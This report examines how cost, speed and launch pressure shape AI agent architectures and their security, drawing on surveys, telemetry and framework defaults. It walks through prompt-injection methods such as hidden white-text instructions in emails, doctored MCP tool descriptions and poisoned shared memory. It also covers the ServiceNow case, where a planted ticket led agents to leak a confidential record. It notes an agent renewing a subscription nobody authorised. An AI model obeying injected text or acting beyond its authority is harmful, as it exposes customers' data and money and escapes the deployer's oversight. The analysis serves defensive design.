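# How commercial pressure shapes the architectures companies choose for AI agents

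## The choices a deployer makes and what would make one less secure

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal by repeatedly calling tools and acting on the results. A tool is any software the model can trigger, such as a database query, a payment or an outgoing email. Companies now use agents for customer service, programming, bookkeeping and research. The deployer, the company that puts an agent to work, usually builds on other firms' products. One firm makes the model, and another may supply a hosted platform or a framework, which is a software library of ready-made parts for agents. The deployer still decides on the architecture, which covers how many agents there are, how they connect, what they remember, which systems they can reach and how much they may do before a person reviews their work.

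These decisions affect the monthly bill and the launch date, which the deployer sees immediately. They also affect how easily an outsider can turn the agent against the company or its customers, which may take far longer to show. If deployers regularly put the bill and the launch date ahead of security, the market favours less secure designs. Checking whether they do requires a clear idea of the options and of what "less secure" means.

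### One support agent, several ways to build it

An online shop might put an agent on its support inbox to read customers' emails, look up orders and issue refunds. When a customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked, the model receives the email along with a system prompt, the shop's standing instructions, which set out its refund policy and describe the tools. The model outputs a request to look up the order. Ordinary software runs the lookup and adds the result to the model's input. The model then outputs its next request, perhaps for a $40 refund, and finally a reply to the customer.

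Each pass through this loop adds tokens and waiting time. Model providers charge by the token, a unit of text roughly as long as a short word.

The loop also makes the risk from an agent different from that of an employee or conventional software. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) compares how the three would process invoices when a software subscription is about to lapse. An employee recognises that renewing is a new commitment and asks a manager. Conventional software stops because renewal falls outside its rules. An agent may infer that renewing helps it process invoices, and attempt the payment. The payment system would accept the transaction, though nobody at the company authorised the contract. OpenAI adds that whoever deployed the agent remains responsible for the outcome.

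The shop could give the whole job to one agent or split it among several in a pattern called a topology. In a star, an orchestrator reads each email, works out what the customer wants and passes the case to a specialist. Google Cloud's *Choose a design pattern for your agentic AI system* gives almost the same example, with a central agent routing order-status questions, returns and refunds. In a chain, the case passes through the agents in a fixed order, and each works from the previous agent's output. One extracts the order number, the next checks eligibility and the last issues the refund. In a mesh, the agents message one another directly, so the returns agent can hand a case to the refunds agent without a coordinator.

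Real systems mix these architectures. In Google Cloud's refund workflow, one agent checks whether the customer bought the item while another checks whether it qualifies for a refund. Fixed program logic then sends the case either to a refund agent or down a separate path towards store credit.

The deployer also chooses how agents store memory. Each agent can keep its own notes, or all of them can read and write a common store. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) tests versions of both, and in its fully shared version every agent sees the complete history of actions, observations and reasoning. In the shop, shared memory means that customers don't have to repeat a problem they have already explained, but also that a false note ("this customer has approval for refunds to any account") can reach every agent that reads the store. *Open Challenges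 in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) notes that shared state both allows coordination and creates an opening for attack, and lists it among the reasons individually safe agents can form an unsafe system.

The deployer also chooses how much the agent may do before a person must approve or review it. The shop might let refunds under $50 go through and hold larger ones for staff. OpenAI suggests judging such a limit by the worst thing the agent can complete before someone or something else has to make an independent decision. By that measure, the shop's exposure is $50 multiplied by the number of refunds the agent can issue before anyone checks the total.

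### Who might attack it

The most obvious attacker is a malicious customer who tells the agent a story and keeps arguing until it grants something the policy forbids. *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (Nakash, Kour et al., 2025) describes this threat to agents that must follow refund and cancellation rules. *Language Model Agents Under Attack* (Zhang, 2025) reports tests of 100 attack scripts across ten service domains and five models. Airline support was the easiest to exploit, and splitting the illicit request into pieces was the most consistently effective technique.

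Stronger models can still be persuaded to break policy. *TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) simulates a retailer with 33 tools and a written policy. A model plays customers who cannot see the policy but adapt to each reply. In one scenario, the customer wants a new gift card sent to an outside email address without the required approval. Claude Opus 4.8 failed in 28% of attack episodes and GPT-5.6 Sol in 36%. The rates rose to 42% and 51% when the customer first asked for, and got, something legitimate and unrelated. These figures somewhat overstate the number of wrongful refunds, because an episode also counts as a failure if the agent resists the attack but then doesn't complete the permitted alternative.

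In indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads while working, such as a web page or a PDF receipt attached to a complaint. Willison (2025) explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that this succeeds because the model receives its owner's instructions and the material it reads as one sequence of tokens, and cannot reliably rank instructions by source. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) calls such a model an "inherently confusable deputy", a privileged helper that a less privileged person can steer into acting for them.

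Both attacks can arrive through a support inbox, since anyone may write in, but the agent has to be designed to handle them differently. It has to treat a lying customer's email as a request and apply the policy to it, while treating an injected instruction in a receipt only as information, even if the text looks like an order.

A third kind of attacker controls part of the system itself. Suppose the shop's order lookup runs through an outside supplier's connector, using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking agents to tools and data. Someone breaks into the supplier and adds an instruction to the tool's description, directing the agent to include the customer's home address in every call. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 197 works on multi-agent security, separates attackers who control a member agent from those who control shared infrastructure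 such as the orchestrator or the memory store. The difference matters to the shop because a compromised orchestrator in a star can reach every specialist, while a compromised order-status agent has only the access the shop gave it, plus whatever the other agents will do at its request.

A design can resist one of these threats well and another badly. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports attacks on agents in 14 simulated domains, including customer service. In "direct" attacks the user is the attacker, while "indirect" attacks use planted content, doctored tools or both. In customer service, 75.1% of indirect attacks and 40.3% of direct ones succeeded against an agent built with Google's ADK framework on Gemini 3 Pro. Against an agent built with OpenClaw on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 75.5% of direct attacks in customer service succeeded. Across all domains,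 however, 41.7% of indirect attacks succeeded against the OpenClaw agent, compared with 55.7% against the Google agent. A buyer who looked at only one kind of attack would rank the two products wrongly for the other.

Within the "indirect" group, attacks through doctored tools alone succeeded against the Google agent 63.4% of the time, compared with 26.7% for attacks through planted content alone. All these rates are for determined attackers, because Chen's team had first refined each attack until it beat a different agent.

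The same caution applies to research on topology. Hagag and colleagues found no arrangement that was safer everywhere, but they tested only attacks by malicious users. They warn that injection, poisoned memory and hostile agents may interact with architecture differently. A claim that a star is safer than a chain is therefore incomplete without the type of attacker.

### Private data, untrusted text and a way out

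Some combinations of access are dangerous however the agents are arranged. Suppose an attacker emails the shop an ordinary question about delivery times and adds, in white text on a white background, an instruction to look up the last fifty orders and include the names and addresses in the reply. The agent reads the email, queries the order database and sends the customers' details to the attacker, who hasn't had to break into any system.

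The theft requires all three conditions. If strangers' text never reaches the agent, the instruction never arrives. If the agent cannot see private data, it has nothing worth sending, and if it has no way to send anything out, the data cannot leave. Willison calls the combination the "lethal trifecta" and points out that there are many ways to send data out. For example, an agent that can load an image from a web address can leak data in the address.

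Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a design rule. Until models can reliably detect and refuse injected instructions, an agent working without supervision should have at most two of three properties in a session: processing untrustworthy input, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and being able to change things or communicate externally. The last property is broader than Willison's, which matters for a refund agent because an injected instruction can make it move money without sending out any data.

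The rule is harder to apply to the shop than to Meta's example, a personal email assistant, because the assistant could ignore messages from strangers and a support inbox has to accept them. The shop could remove the agent's access to the order database, but the agent could then answer only general questions. It could pay staff to approve each reply and refund. Or it could limit the agent's access so that the lookup tool returns only the logged-in customer's orders and refunds go only to the original payment method. An attacker using the white text would then get only their own order history.

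Approval also protects less than it appears to. OpenAI notes that approving an outgoing message does not undo the reading of sensitive records or close other permitted ways for data to leave, and Meta concedes that people click through warnings without reading them. The rule also does little to stop a customer who is logged in to the right account and lies to get an undeserved refund on a real order.

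### What pushes the decision

Five commercial pressures affect these choices: running cost, response time, time to launch, the share of tasks the agent completes, and what customers ask for.

Cost and response time mostly rise together, because each extra model call adds to both. Google Cloud tells developers that an orchestrator requires more calls than a single agent, that a reviewing agent adds at least one more per task, and that the all-to-all mesh is the most complex and costly pattern to build. It recommends a single agent for a quick prototype. That is sensible engineering advice, but it also tends to give one agent access to the inbox, the order database and the refund tool. The guide asks developers to start with four requirements: the task, speed, cost and the need for human involvement. Security is not listed separately, though human involvement covers safety-critical operations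 and the guide later calls for access controls on each specialist agent.

The desire to complete more tasks puts less obvious pressure on safeguards. When a safeguard turns away honest customers, the loss appears in the shop's figures the next morning, but the thefts it prevented don't appear at all. Customer demand can work against oversight more directly. Meta expects its rule to be a bad fit for some highly sought-after uses, such as background work where stopping for a person's approval defeats the purpose.

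It would be a mistake to assume that these pressures always favour the weaker design. Hashemi Rad and colleagues tried two defences on their simulated retailer. One was a set of fixed checks, written from the refund policy as ordinary code, which needs no extra model call. The other had a second model verify each proposed change. The fixed checks cut failures under attack by 8.4 percentage points on average and the second model by 9.4. But on a combined score, which rewards refusing the attack only as far as the agent also serves honest customers, the fixed checks gained 8.6 points and the second model 2.0. The option with the lower running cost was the better buy. (Neither was a cure: about 30% of attacks still caused a failure.)

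### Four tests

"Commercial pressure makes agents less secure" can mean several things, and evidence for one of them may leave the others open. Four questions pull them apart:

1. Does the choice save money or time, or win sales?
2. Is it less secure than an available alternative for the same task?
3. Does the pattern hold across deployers?
4. Does the deployer escape part of the loss?

Asking whether a choice saved money rules out plain mistakes. A company that pays for an elaborate mesh of agents and ends up easier to attack has chosen badly, but saving money doesn't explain the choice.

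The comparison with an alternative needs the most care. An agent that cannot issue refunds is safer than one that can, but it doesn't do the job. A fair comparison holds the task fixed, names the threat and changes as little else as possible, though Yang and colleagues warn that a change of architecture often alters topology, memory and authority all at once. Chen and colleagues came close to a fair comparison by keeping the same model, GPT-5.2, and replacing the OpenAI Agents SDK with OpenClaw as the software around it. The success rate fell from 58.8% to 38.6% for direct attacks and from 46.7% to 35.6% for indirect ones, while completion of ordinary tasks fell from 80.5% to 78.5%. OpenClaw was therefore a more secure alternative, but whether the two-point drop in completion is acceptable depends on the deployer. For a shop with 10,000 cases a month, it would mean roughly 200 more for staff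 to finish.

A pattern exists when many deployers under the same pressure make the same choice, or when they inherit the same weakness from a common source such as a product's default settings. One shop with a careless refund limit is not enough to establish a pattern. Cases where the cheap option is also the safer one should be counted as evidence against it.

If the answer to those three questions is yes, the market tends towards less secure designs. It is a market failure only if the answer to the fourth is also yes. When a customer talks the agent into a wrongful refund, the shop bears most of the loss. It can compare that loss with a reviewer's wages and may reasonably decide to tolerate some fraud, even though this leaves the agent less secure. When an attacker steals fifty home addresses, much of the harm falls on the people who live there, who had no say in how the shop built its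 agent. Economists call this kind of cost an externality. The shop has less reason to pay to prevent it, even if it fully understands the risk.

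## What deployers say drives their choices and what their systems show

Companies rarely publish how their agents work, so most evidence about commercial pressure comes from asking the people who build them. A smaller part comes from telemetry, the records that running software sends to a monitoring service. Engineers can explain their motives, which telemetry cannot capture, but they may describe a system as tidier than it is. When sources seem to contradict each other, it is usually because they cover different companies or address different questions.

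### What 20 teams told researchers

Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed account in *Measuring Agents in Production*. Between April and November 2025 they interviewed 20 teams, 14 with an agent in full production and six running a final pilot. The agents did jobs such as preparing insurance approvals and diagnosing software outages. An online survey of people who build agents drew 306 valid responses, and the main figures use the 86 that described a system in production or pilot. Respondents could skip any question, so many percentages are based on fewer answers: 66 on motives, 60 on autonomy and fewer than 30 on data handling.

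The sample is not random. Pan and colleagues found the teams largely through professional networks and agent events, and recruited survey respondents at similar events, through a Berkeley course and on social media. Some of the researchers work for IBM or the bank Intesa Sanpaolo, and the funders include Amazon, Google and other firms that sell AI services. The researchers describe the result as a picture of the leading edge. The main figures cover only deployed systems, so they leave out any company that considered an agent and decided against it, perhaps for security reasons.

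Asked why they had built an agent, 80% chose higher productivity and 72% chose fewer hours of human work. Only 12% chose risk mitigation, meaning that they use an agent to reduce some risk. These answers show what deployers expect to get for their money, not how carefully they guard their agents. Pan and colleagues add that a company can measure saved time immediately, while a reduction in risk takes much longer to demonstrate. Docker's *What's Holding Back AI Agents*, based on a survey by the company, which sells tools for packaging and running software, also reports more emphasis on productivity and efficiency than on revenue growth or cost cutting.

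The hardest problem for these teams is reliability, getting the right result every time, and it strongly affects architecture. In 16 of the 20 interviewed cases, the team had laid out the sequence of work in advance. One insurance agent always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. The model works freely within each stage but doesn't choose the stages. Only one team let its agent explore without such a plan, and that team confined the agent to a sandbox, a sealed-off environment, and ran automated tests on its output.

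In a survey by Pan and colleagues, 68% of the 60 respondents said their agent takes fewer than ten steps before a person intervenes, and 47% said fewer than five. The limits were looser when the researchers also included prototypes and research systems, and they conclude that companies restrict agents more as they move toward production. That is plausible, but they compared different systems rather than following any one from prototype to launch.

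An online shop that followed this pattern would have its agent look up the order, check it against the refund policy and draft a refund for staff to approve. The owner might require approval only because the agent sometimes misreads the policy, but fraudulent refund requests would have to go through the same step.

### Quality before security

The interviewed teams also told Pan and colleagues that they currently put quality and correctness ahead of security. This is the most direct evidence that deployers treat security as secondary.

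The teams mostly relied on restricting the agent. Six gave it read-only access, so it could propose changes but not make them. Three kept it in a sandbox or simulation. One wrote software that sat between the agent and the production tools and exposed only selected functions. Another gave the agent the same permissions as the person using it, and found that the agent could bypass them when tools and documents had conflicting permissions.

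Read-only access would stop the shop's agent from paying a false refund, but not necessarily from leaking customers' addresses. Of 29 survey respondents, 20 said their system retrieves confidential data and 19 said it takes in live input from users, so at least ten systems must do both. The survey doesn't show how many of those users are from outside the company, and about half of the surveyed systems mainly serve a company's own employees.

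Pan and colleagues suggest that security is a low priority partly because agents are used internally, where mistakes do less damage and someone is on hand to correct them. This explanation fits their survey better than their interviews. Teams put quality first in the interviews, where 15 of the 20 teams served outside business customers.

The survey also cannot confirm that security comes second, because security was not a separate answer, so the claim rests mainly on 20 conversations. Respondents ranked five broad groups of challenges. One group combined resistance to attack with testing and connecting to old systems, and another combined privacy with user trust and regulation. The group that 38% ranked hardest, "core technical performance", combined reliability with response time, growth in users and computing resources.

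### Where security ranks depends on the question

Larger surveys do list security separately, but their results differ on how important it is. LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering* reports 1,340 responses to a public survey that ran from 18 November to 2 December 2025. Of the respondents, 32% named quality as the biggest barrier to putting agents into production, and 20% named response time. Among respondents at firms with more than 2,000 staff, security ranked second, at 24.9%, but this group made up only 18% of the sample, or about 240 people. Almost half of all respondents worked at firms with fewer than 100 staff, and 63% worked in technology, so the overall ranking largely reflects small technology companies.

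Several other vendors have asked about barriers. They include ChapsVision, which sells enterprise AI software and published *The State of Enterprise Agentic AI in 2026 Report* (2026); DataRobot (2026), which sells a platform for building agents; and Dynatrace, which sells monitoring software. Docker's *The State of Agentic AI Report* draws on developers and technical leaders, whom Docker chose because they adopt new technology early.

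| Source | Who answered | Subject of the question | Most common answer | Place of security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | About 29 builders of deployed agents | Hardest challenge | Technical performance, 38% | No separate answer |
| LangChain | 1,340 people, mostly at smaller firms | Biggest barrier to production | Quality, 32% | Second at firms with over 2,000 staff |
| ChapsVision | 740 leaders | Barriers to agents | Reliability, 43% | In the top three |
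| Docker | Developers and technical leaders | Barriers to expanding agent use | Security, 40% | First |
| Dynatrace | 919 leaders | Blockers to autonomous operation | Security, privacy and compliance, 52% | First |
| DataRobot | 413 practitioners and leaders | Blockers to mission-critical agents | Security risks, 73% | First |

Companies tend to rank security higher when asked about giving an agent more to do than when asked about getting it to work. The same company can truthfully answer "quality" to one question and "security" to the other. A shop whose agent can only draft refunds worries mainly about whether the drafts are right, and starts to worry about security when someone proposes letting the agent pay them. If this explains the different answers, "quality comes first" describes agents that companies have already restricted, and doesn't show that the same companies would readily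 give agents more power.

The percentages are hard to compare. DataRobot's three most common answers add up to 172%, so respondents could evidently choose several, whereas LangChain describes its figure as the share who named quality as their primary obstacle. The companies that wrote the survey questions also have an interest in the results, though the answers may still be honest. Dynatrace, which sells monitoring software, reports that managing and monitoring agents at scale is almost as large an obstacle as security, and LangChain, which sells tools for testing agents, reports that the main obstacle is quality.

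### Speed matters when someone is waiting

A fifth of LangChain's respondents named response time as their main barrier. In Pan and colleagues' survey, however, 66% of 53 respondents could accept waits of minutes or longer, and 17% had set no limit. On a separate question about deployment problems, about 15% called latency critical and 59% called it marginal.

The two groups were building agents for different work. Customer service was the most common main use among LangChain's respondents, at 26.5%, and customers in a chat window notice even short delays. Most of the agents in Pan and colleagues' interviews worked in the background, some in hourly or overnight batches. An answer in five minutes is quick for a nurse who would otherwise have to work through a patient's insurance details. Only five of the 20 agents had to respond in real time. These included voice agents, whose developers named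 latency as their main challenge because the agents have to keep pace with human speech.

Deployers' priorities also vary with traffic. Cleanlab sells tools for catching unreliable AI output, and its survey of engineering leaders, *AI Agents in Production 2025* (2025), found that cost was the top concern in small deployments, while latency and reliability mattered most in busy ones.

Speed is therefore a poor reason to leave out a security check in background work. Having a second model review each refund adds some delay, which is acceptable when the shop answers by email but perhaps not by telephone. Pressure for speed can also lead companies to restrict their agents. Some of the teams Pan and colleagues interviewed capped the number of steps or model calls partly to keep waiting times down, and these caps also give a hijacked agent fewer chances to act.

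### What the telemetry records

All of those figures, including the number of steps agents take, are self-reported. Datadog's *State of AI Engineering*, published in April 2026, instead uses records from more than a thousand customers of its monitoring software. Datadog has an interest in showing that agents need monitoring, and it acknowledges that its customers take software infrastructure more seriously and use cloud services more than most companies do.

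In these records, 59% of requests to agent applications made a single service call, and 18% made three or more. Datadog concludes that most agents are still "monolithic", or built as one unit. That fits the simple designs that Pan and colleagues describe. However, the number of service calls doesn't show how many agents a system uses, because several agents can run inside one service and a single agent can call several services.

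The numbers on framework use look the most contradictory. Datadog found that almost 18% of organisations used frameworks at the beginning of 2026, up from just over 9% a year earlier. In Pan and colleagues' survey, 61% of about 29 respondents used one, but only three of the 20 teams they interviewed did. The other 17 had written their own code to call the models directly.

Each figure describes a different population. Datadog searched the components of monitored software for a list of known frameworks, and does not say whether every organisation in its total builds agents. Pan and colleagues recruited survey respondents partly at agent events, which may attract people who like to try frameworks. Of their 20 interviews, 15 were with established companies, which can usually spare engineers to build in-house. Two of the interviewed teams started with a framework such as CrewAI and replaced it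 before launch.

The teams said they wrote their own code because it had to fit their existing systems, because the basic agent loop is simple and, in some companies, because security rules ban certain outside libraries. The interviews therefore cannot show that frameworks are rare. Datadog's figures cannot establish that most agents lack a framework, but they do show that framework use among its customers roughly doubled in a year, at both small and large companies.

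With prompt caching, model providers reuse earlier processing of identical text at the start of a request and charge less for that text. Datadog estimates that system prompts made up 69% of input tokens, and much of that text repeats from call to call. Yet only 28% of calls to models that support caching reused any of it. Datadog suspects that the usual cause is changing material too near the beginning of the prompt, which prevents reuse of everything after it.

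Many deployers seem to be passing up a discount that would leave the agent's behaviour unchanged, although some of the other 72% of calls have nothing to reuse. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that token bills dominate their design decisions. It fits better with engineers being short of time, or with the bills being too small to be worth reducing.

Datadog's figures do not cover permissions or human approval, which matter a great deal for security. The evidence on those parts of the architecture is still what people say about their systems.

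### Costs and caution in late 2026

Most of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed in 2025 considered running costs negligible compared with the wages of the doctors or senior engineers whose time the agent saved. Seventeen of the 20 teams used proprietary models, and ten named then-leading models from Anthropic or OpenAI. Cost did matter in high-volume work, and one team doing such work had trained an open model to run on hardware its company already owned. LangChain found that fewer people named cost as a barrier than in previous years.

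Managers have since begun to watch costs more closely. In September 2026 the audit and advisory firm KPMG reported that 74% of the leaders it surveyed required a cost review before approving an AI project, up from 61% a quarter earlier, and that 43% enforced budgets for tokens or computing. Three months before, KPMG's *AI Investment and Agent Deployment Hold Steady Amid Growing Focus on Pragmatism* (2026) had found that only 26% of organisations could see in real time what it cost to run AI at scale. Heavier use may partly explain the closer scrutiny. Datadog found that the average request at its median customer had more than doubled in length within a year.

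Controlling costs can also improve security, because a token budget that stops a runaway agent limits how long an attacker can keep a hijacked one working. *One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending* (Plumb, 2026) describes a survey by the news site VentureBeat in which 21% of 107 companies relied only on checks such as reading logs after the event. Better cost control would also make these companies more secure.

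The same survey asked what companies look for when they buy software to coordinate agents. Flexibility came first (29%), followed by security and permissions (17%), reliability (15%), and control over what agents do (15%). Total cost drew 4%, and latency and memory performance 2%. All the published answers add up to 100%, which suggests that each respondent gave one main reason. If so, cost could have ranked second for every other respondent and still scored 4%.

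VentureBeat's later surveys suggest growing caution about autonomy. Plumb (2026) reports in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* that, among organisations with autonomous agents, the share expecting to keep human approval for changes to live systems rose from 20% in July to 42% in August. Of the respondents whose organisations test agents and other AI features before release, 61% had seen at least one pass its tests and then fail in front of customers within the past year. Such failures could explain the caution, although the survey did not ask for a reason.

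Concern about attacks seems a less likely reason for these limits. When asked which reliability or evaluation spending would grow most, 30% of the August respondents picked human review and 11% picked safety and policy evaluation, which includes testing whether an agent refuses when it should. As in the 2025 interviews, companies appear to limit their agents mainly because the agents make mistakes.

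There is also reason to doubt a doubling in one month. VentureBeat surveyed a different self-selected group of readers and panel members each time, and the August group of 140 included more people with the final say over purchases. The shift towards caution also appeared among those decision-makers alone, so the change in job titles does not fully explain it. But other results have also changed abruptly. Microsoft was the most common main platform for coordinating agents among Plumb's 107 companies, whereas Marshall (2026), in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, reports that OpenAI led VentureBeat's August survey with 33% of 162 companies.

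KPMG's figures have a similar problem and don't reliably show how fast multi-agent systems are spreading. In June, KPMG put the share of organisations orchestrating several agents at 18%, up from 9%, according to CFO Dive. KPMG's September page gives 25% for multi-agent systems and 6% for each of the two previous quarters. The page describes the 25% in one place as organisations that have deployed such systems and in another as those "developing or deploying" them.

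### How well the evidence supports each pressure

The evidence is strongest for pressure to complete tasks correctly, which appears in the interviews with deployed teams, in LangChain's much larger survey and in the reports of agents that passed their tests and then failed customers. Pressure for fast responses is also well supported, but only for live service. The evidence on running cost is mixed. Many teams in 2025 could afford to ignore it, but by late 2026 more companies were reviewing and capping it.

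Time to launch is harder to judge, because none of these surveys covered whether companies had dropped safeguards to meet a deadline. Some findings suggest that engineering time is scarce. Pan and colleagues found that teams prefer writing instructions for a ready-made model to training their own, partly because training takes more work and may have to be repeated when the model changes. In *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026), 70% of respondents whose companies had replaced the model in a working application said the swap took at least a few weeks of extra engineering. That extra work gives a company a reason to leave a working system alone, including its security weaknesses, although this is an inference and the respondents did not report it.

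Customer demand barely features in these surveys as a reason for choosing an architecture. KPMG found in an earlier quarter that 75% of leaders considered security, compliance and auditability the most critical requirements for deploying agents, but the leaders were describing their own priorities rather than their customers' demands.

The commercial pressure with the most evidence behind it often produces a restricted agent, which follows a fixed sequence of a few steps and has a person approve the result. Such an agent is usually harder to misuse than a less restricted one, so commercial pressure and security can favour the same design. However, the protection is partly accidental. A shop might require staff to approve refunds because its agent misreads the refund policy. Once a better model reads the policy correctly, the shop has a reason to drop that requirement. The new model may still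 follow an instruction hidden in a receipt, and staff would no longer be checking the refund.

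## Choosing a framework or platform and accepting its defaults

A company that builds an agent on another firm's software inherits dozens of settings, and many are still in place at launch. To change a default, an engineer has to know that the setting exists, work out what a stricter value would break and test the result. The supplier wins users when a newcomer's first agent works within minutes, and a default that makes the agent stop for approval before its first tool call would make the product less appealing in a demonstration.

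Suppliers' own sample code shows this pressure. In its guide to connecting models with MCP servers, OpenAI explains that its API asks for approval by default before sharing data with an outside server, but the guide's first example sets approval to "never". That is fair for an example that only searches public documentation, and OpenAI recommends approvals for sensitive data. But a later example that reads someone's Google Calendar also uses "never", as does the Python example in OpenAI's *Integrations and observability*. OpenAI adds that developers can skip approvals "for reduced latency" once they trust a server.

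The complete example in Microsoft's *Using function tools with human in the loop approvals* also lets a tool run without asking for approval. According to a comment in the code, this keeps the sample short, and developers should require approval in production. Developers who copy the function without reading the comment may deploy a tool that runs without approval.

Tightening a default can break working software. In June 2026, westey-m (2026), a contributor to Microsoft's framework, proposed in *Require approval for file-access tools with read-only auto-approval* that all six tools for handling files in a shared store should need approval. Until then only deletion had needed it, so an agent could overwrite files with no oversight. An automated review warned that the change would break an existing sample, and westey-m fixed the sample by adding a rule that approves every file tool automatically.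 Even under the stricter default, a developer who started from that sample would get an agent that uses every file tool without asking for approval. Demonstrations can also favour stricter settings, since one of westey-m's reasons for the change was to show off the framework's new approval feature.

### What the frameworks allow by default

The table below covers MCP and five frameworks. LangGraph, made by LangChain, represents an agent's work as a graph of steps, and CrewAI gives each agent a role in a "crew". The OpenAI Agents SDK (software development kit), Microsoft Agent Framework and Strands Agents are more general toolkits. Most entries come from suppliers' documentation: CrewAI's *Agents*, LangChain's *recursion_limit*, Strands Agents' *strands.types.agent*, and OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, *Running agents* and release notes. Two come from developers' blogs, Dev Leader's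 *Tool Approval and Human-in-the-Loop in Microsoft Agent Framework* (2026) and Vaughan's *MCP Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* (2026).

"Open" means that the agent may act unless the deployer restricts it, and "restrictive" means that the deployer has to grant the freedom.

| Setting | Product | Default | Type | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool approval | Microsoft Agent Framework | Tools run without asking | Open | Dev Leader, March 2026 |
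| Tool approval | OpenAI Agents SDK | Developer's own tools run unless marked for approval | Open | OpenAI, undated |
| Tool approval | OpenAI's interface to MCP servers | Asks before sharing data | Restrictive | OpenAI, December 2026 |
| Tool approval | MCP | Unlabelled tools count as destructive | Restrictive, but only a hint | Vaughan, April 2026 |
| Delegation | CrewAI | Off | Restrictive, tightened | CrewAI, June 2026 |
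| Memory | CrewAI | Off | Restrictive | CrewAI, December 2026 |
| Memory | OpenAI Agents SDK | Developer chooses how to carry history over | No preset | OpenAI, undated |
| Code execution | CrewAI | No built-in tool | Restrictive, tightened | CrewAI, December 2026 |
| Local files copied into the sandbox | OpenAI Agents SDK | Working folder only | Restrictive, tightened | OpenAI, version 0.17.0 |
| Authentication | MCP servers | Varies by server | Open | OpenAI, December 2026 |
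| Step limit | LangGraph | 25 steps | Restrictive | LangChain, August 2026 |
| Step limit | CrewAI | 20 steps, no time limit | Restrictive on steps | CrewAI, June 2026 |
| Step limit | OpenAI Agents SDK (JavaScript) | 10 turns | Restrictive | OpenAI, version 0.10.0 |
| Step limit | Strands Agents | None | Open | Strands Agents, undated |

Most of these frameworks limit how long an agent can run, but two of the largest suppliers let a developer's own tools act without approval. This pattern fits the commercial explanation, because a newcomer's demonstration rarely reaches 25 steps, while an approval request would interrupt it immediately. The suppliers don't give this as their reason. Step limits control token costs much better than they protect customers, because a hijacked support agent needs only two or three steps to look up an order and email the customer's address to a thief.

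Some defaults have become stricter. CrewAI offered built-in code execution in version 1.13.0 but has since removed it, and now directs developers to outside sandbox services "for secure code execution". It also now stops any task in which an agent makes the same tool call five times and gets the same result, and deployers cannot turn this off. OpenAI narrowed its sandbox's access to local files to close what it called a "boundary issue". CrewAI's *Customize Agents* notes that delegation is "now" off by default but doesn't explain the change, and the sample code under its heading "Disabling Delegation for an Agent" turns delegation on.

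Other changes help agents finish their tasks. OpenAI's *Release process/changelog* records that since version 0.8.0 of the Python kit, a failed call to a local MCP tool can return an error message to the model instead of ending the run, as it did before. The agent can then try something else, but it also reads text from a tool that has just malfunctioned. The same version that loosened this behaviour also added a safeguard, a built-in way to pause for human approval.

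These products also change quickly. LangChain released five versions of LangGraph between 5 and 20 November 2026, and OpenAI released version 0.26.0 of its Python kit on 24 November. Documentation can fall behind or contradict itself. For example, CrewAI's two guides give different step limits, 20 and 25. A deployer should read default values from the installed software and use published comparisons, including the table above, as a guide to which defaults to check.

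Even a restrictive default may protect less than it appears to. By default, MCP treats an unlabeled tool as capable of making destructive changes. But the label comes from the server that offers the tool, and the agent's software may ignore it. Vaughan describes how Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent, uses these labels to decide when to ask for approval. An attacker who took over the supplier of a shop's refund tool could relabel the tool as read-only.

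OpenAI's automatic checks, which it calls guardrails, have a similar gap. A check on incoming text runs only for the first agent in a chain. If a shop's first agent reads a customer's email and a second agent later opens the attached receipt, that check never examines the receipt. OpenAI therefore advises developers to put validation next to the tool that makes the change, such as the one that issues refunds.

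### How a planted ticket recruited a second agent at ServiceNow

Many deployers write no code and instead configure ready-made agents on a hosted platform, where default settings can group several agents without anyone deciding that they should work together. ServiceNow, for example, sells software for help desks and other internal services, and its Now Assist product adds agents to that software. In 2025 Aaron Costello, then head of security research at the software security company AppOmni, showed how someone without access to a confidential ticket could use those agents to read it.

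Now Assist let agents find and call on one another, a feature ServiceNow called agent discovery. It depended on three settings, all on by default. The language model had to support discovery, and both models on offer did. The agents had to belong to the same team, and ServiceNow automatically grouped agents that a company deployed to the same chat assistant. Each agent also had to be discoverable, and ServiceNow marked it as discoverable when it was published. A background component then searched the team for the most suitable agent whenever a task needed one. According to AppOmni, most users and even administrators did not know this component existed.

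Costello deployed two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents so that only an administrator could use them. One read incident tickets and categorised them. The other could read, create and update records across a wide range of tables. Costello then created an ordinary user who could file tickets but not read other people's. This user planted an instruction in the description of a new ticket to copy the text of a confidential ticket into the new one, and to find other agents if the agent reading the ticket could not do this alone.

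The attack began when the administrator set the categorising agent to work on the planted ticket. The agent followed the instruction and brought in the agent that could edit records. Now Assist agents normally run with the permissions of whoever started the conversation, in this case the administrator, so they could read the confidential ticket. The agents copied its contents into the attacker's own ticket, where the attacker could read them. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In further tests, Costello got agents to give a malicious user the administrator role and to email data out of the company.

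AppOmni reports that ServiceNow's security team confirmed the behaviour was intended and clarified the documentation. The Hacker News carried the same account in November 2025. Agents were supposed to find help without a person designing the workflow, but calling the behaviour intended doesn't address the objection that an agent reading strangers' text could call on a much more powerful one.

AppOmni's article promotes the company's own product, AgentGuard, which monitors agents for this kind of attack, so AppOmni has a commercial interest in the finding. That is little reason to doubt the demonstration, which AppOmni describes in enough detail for others to repeat. It is a stronger reason to discount Costello's warning that companies which haven't examined their settings are "likely already at risk". AppOmni reports no attack on a real customer and doesn't estimate how many customers kept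 the defaults.

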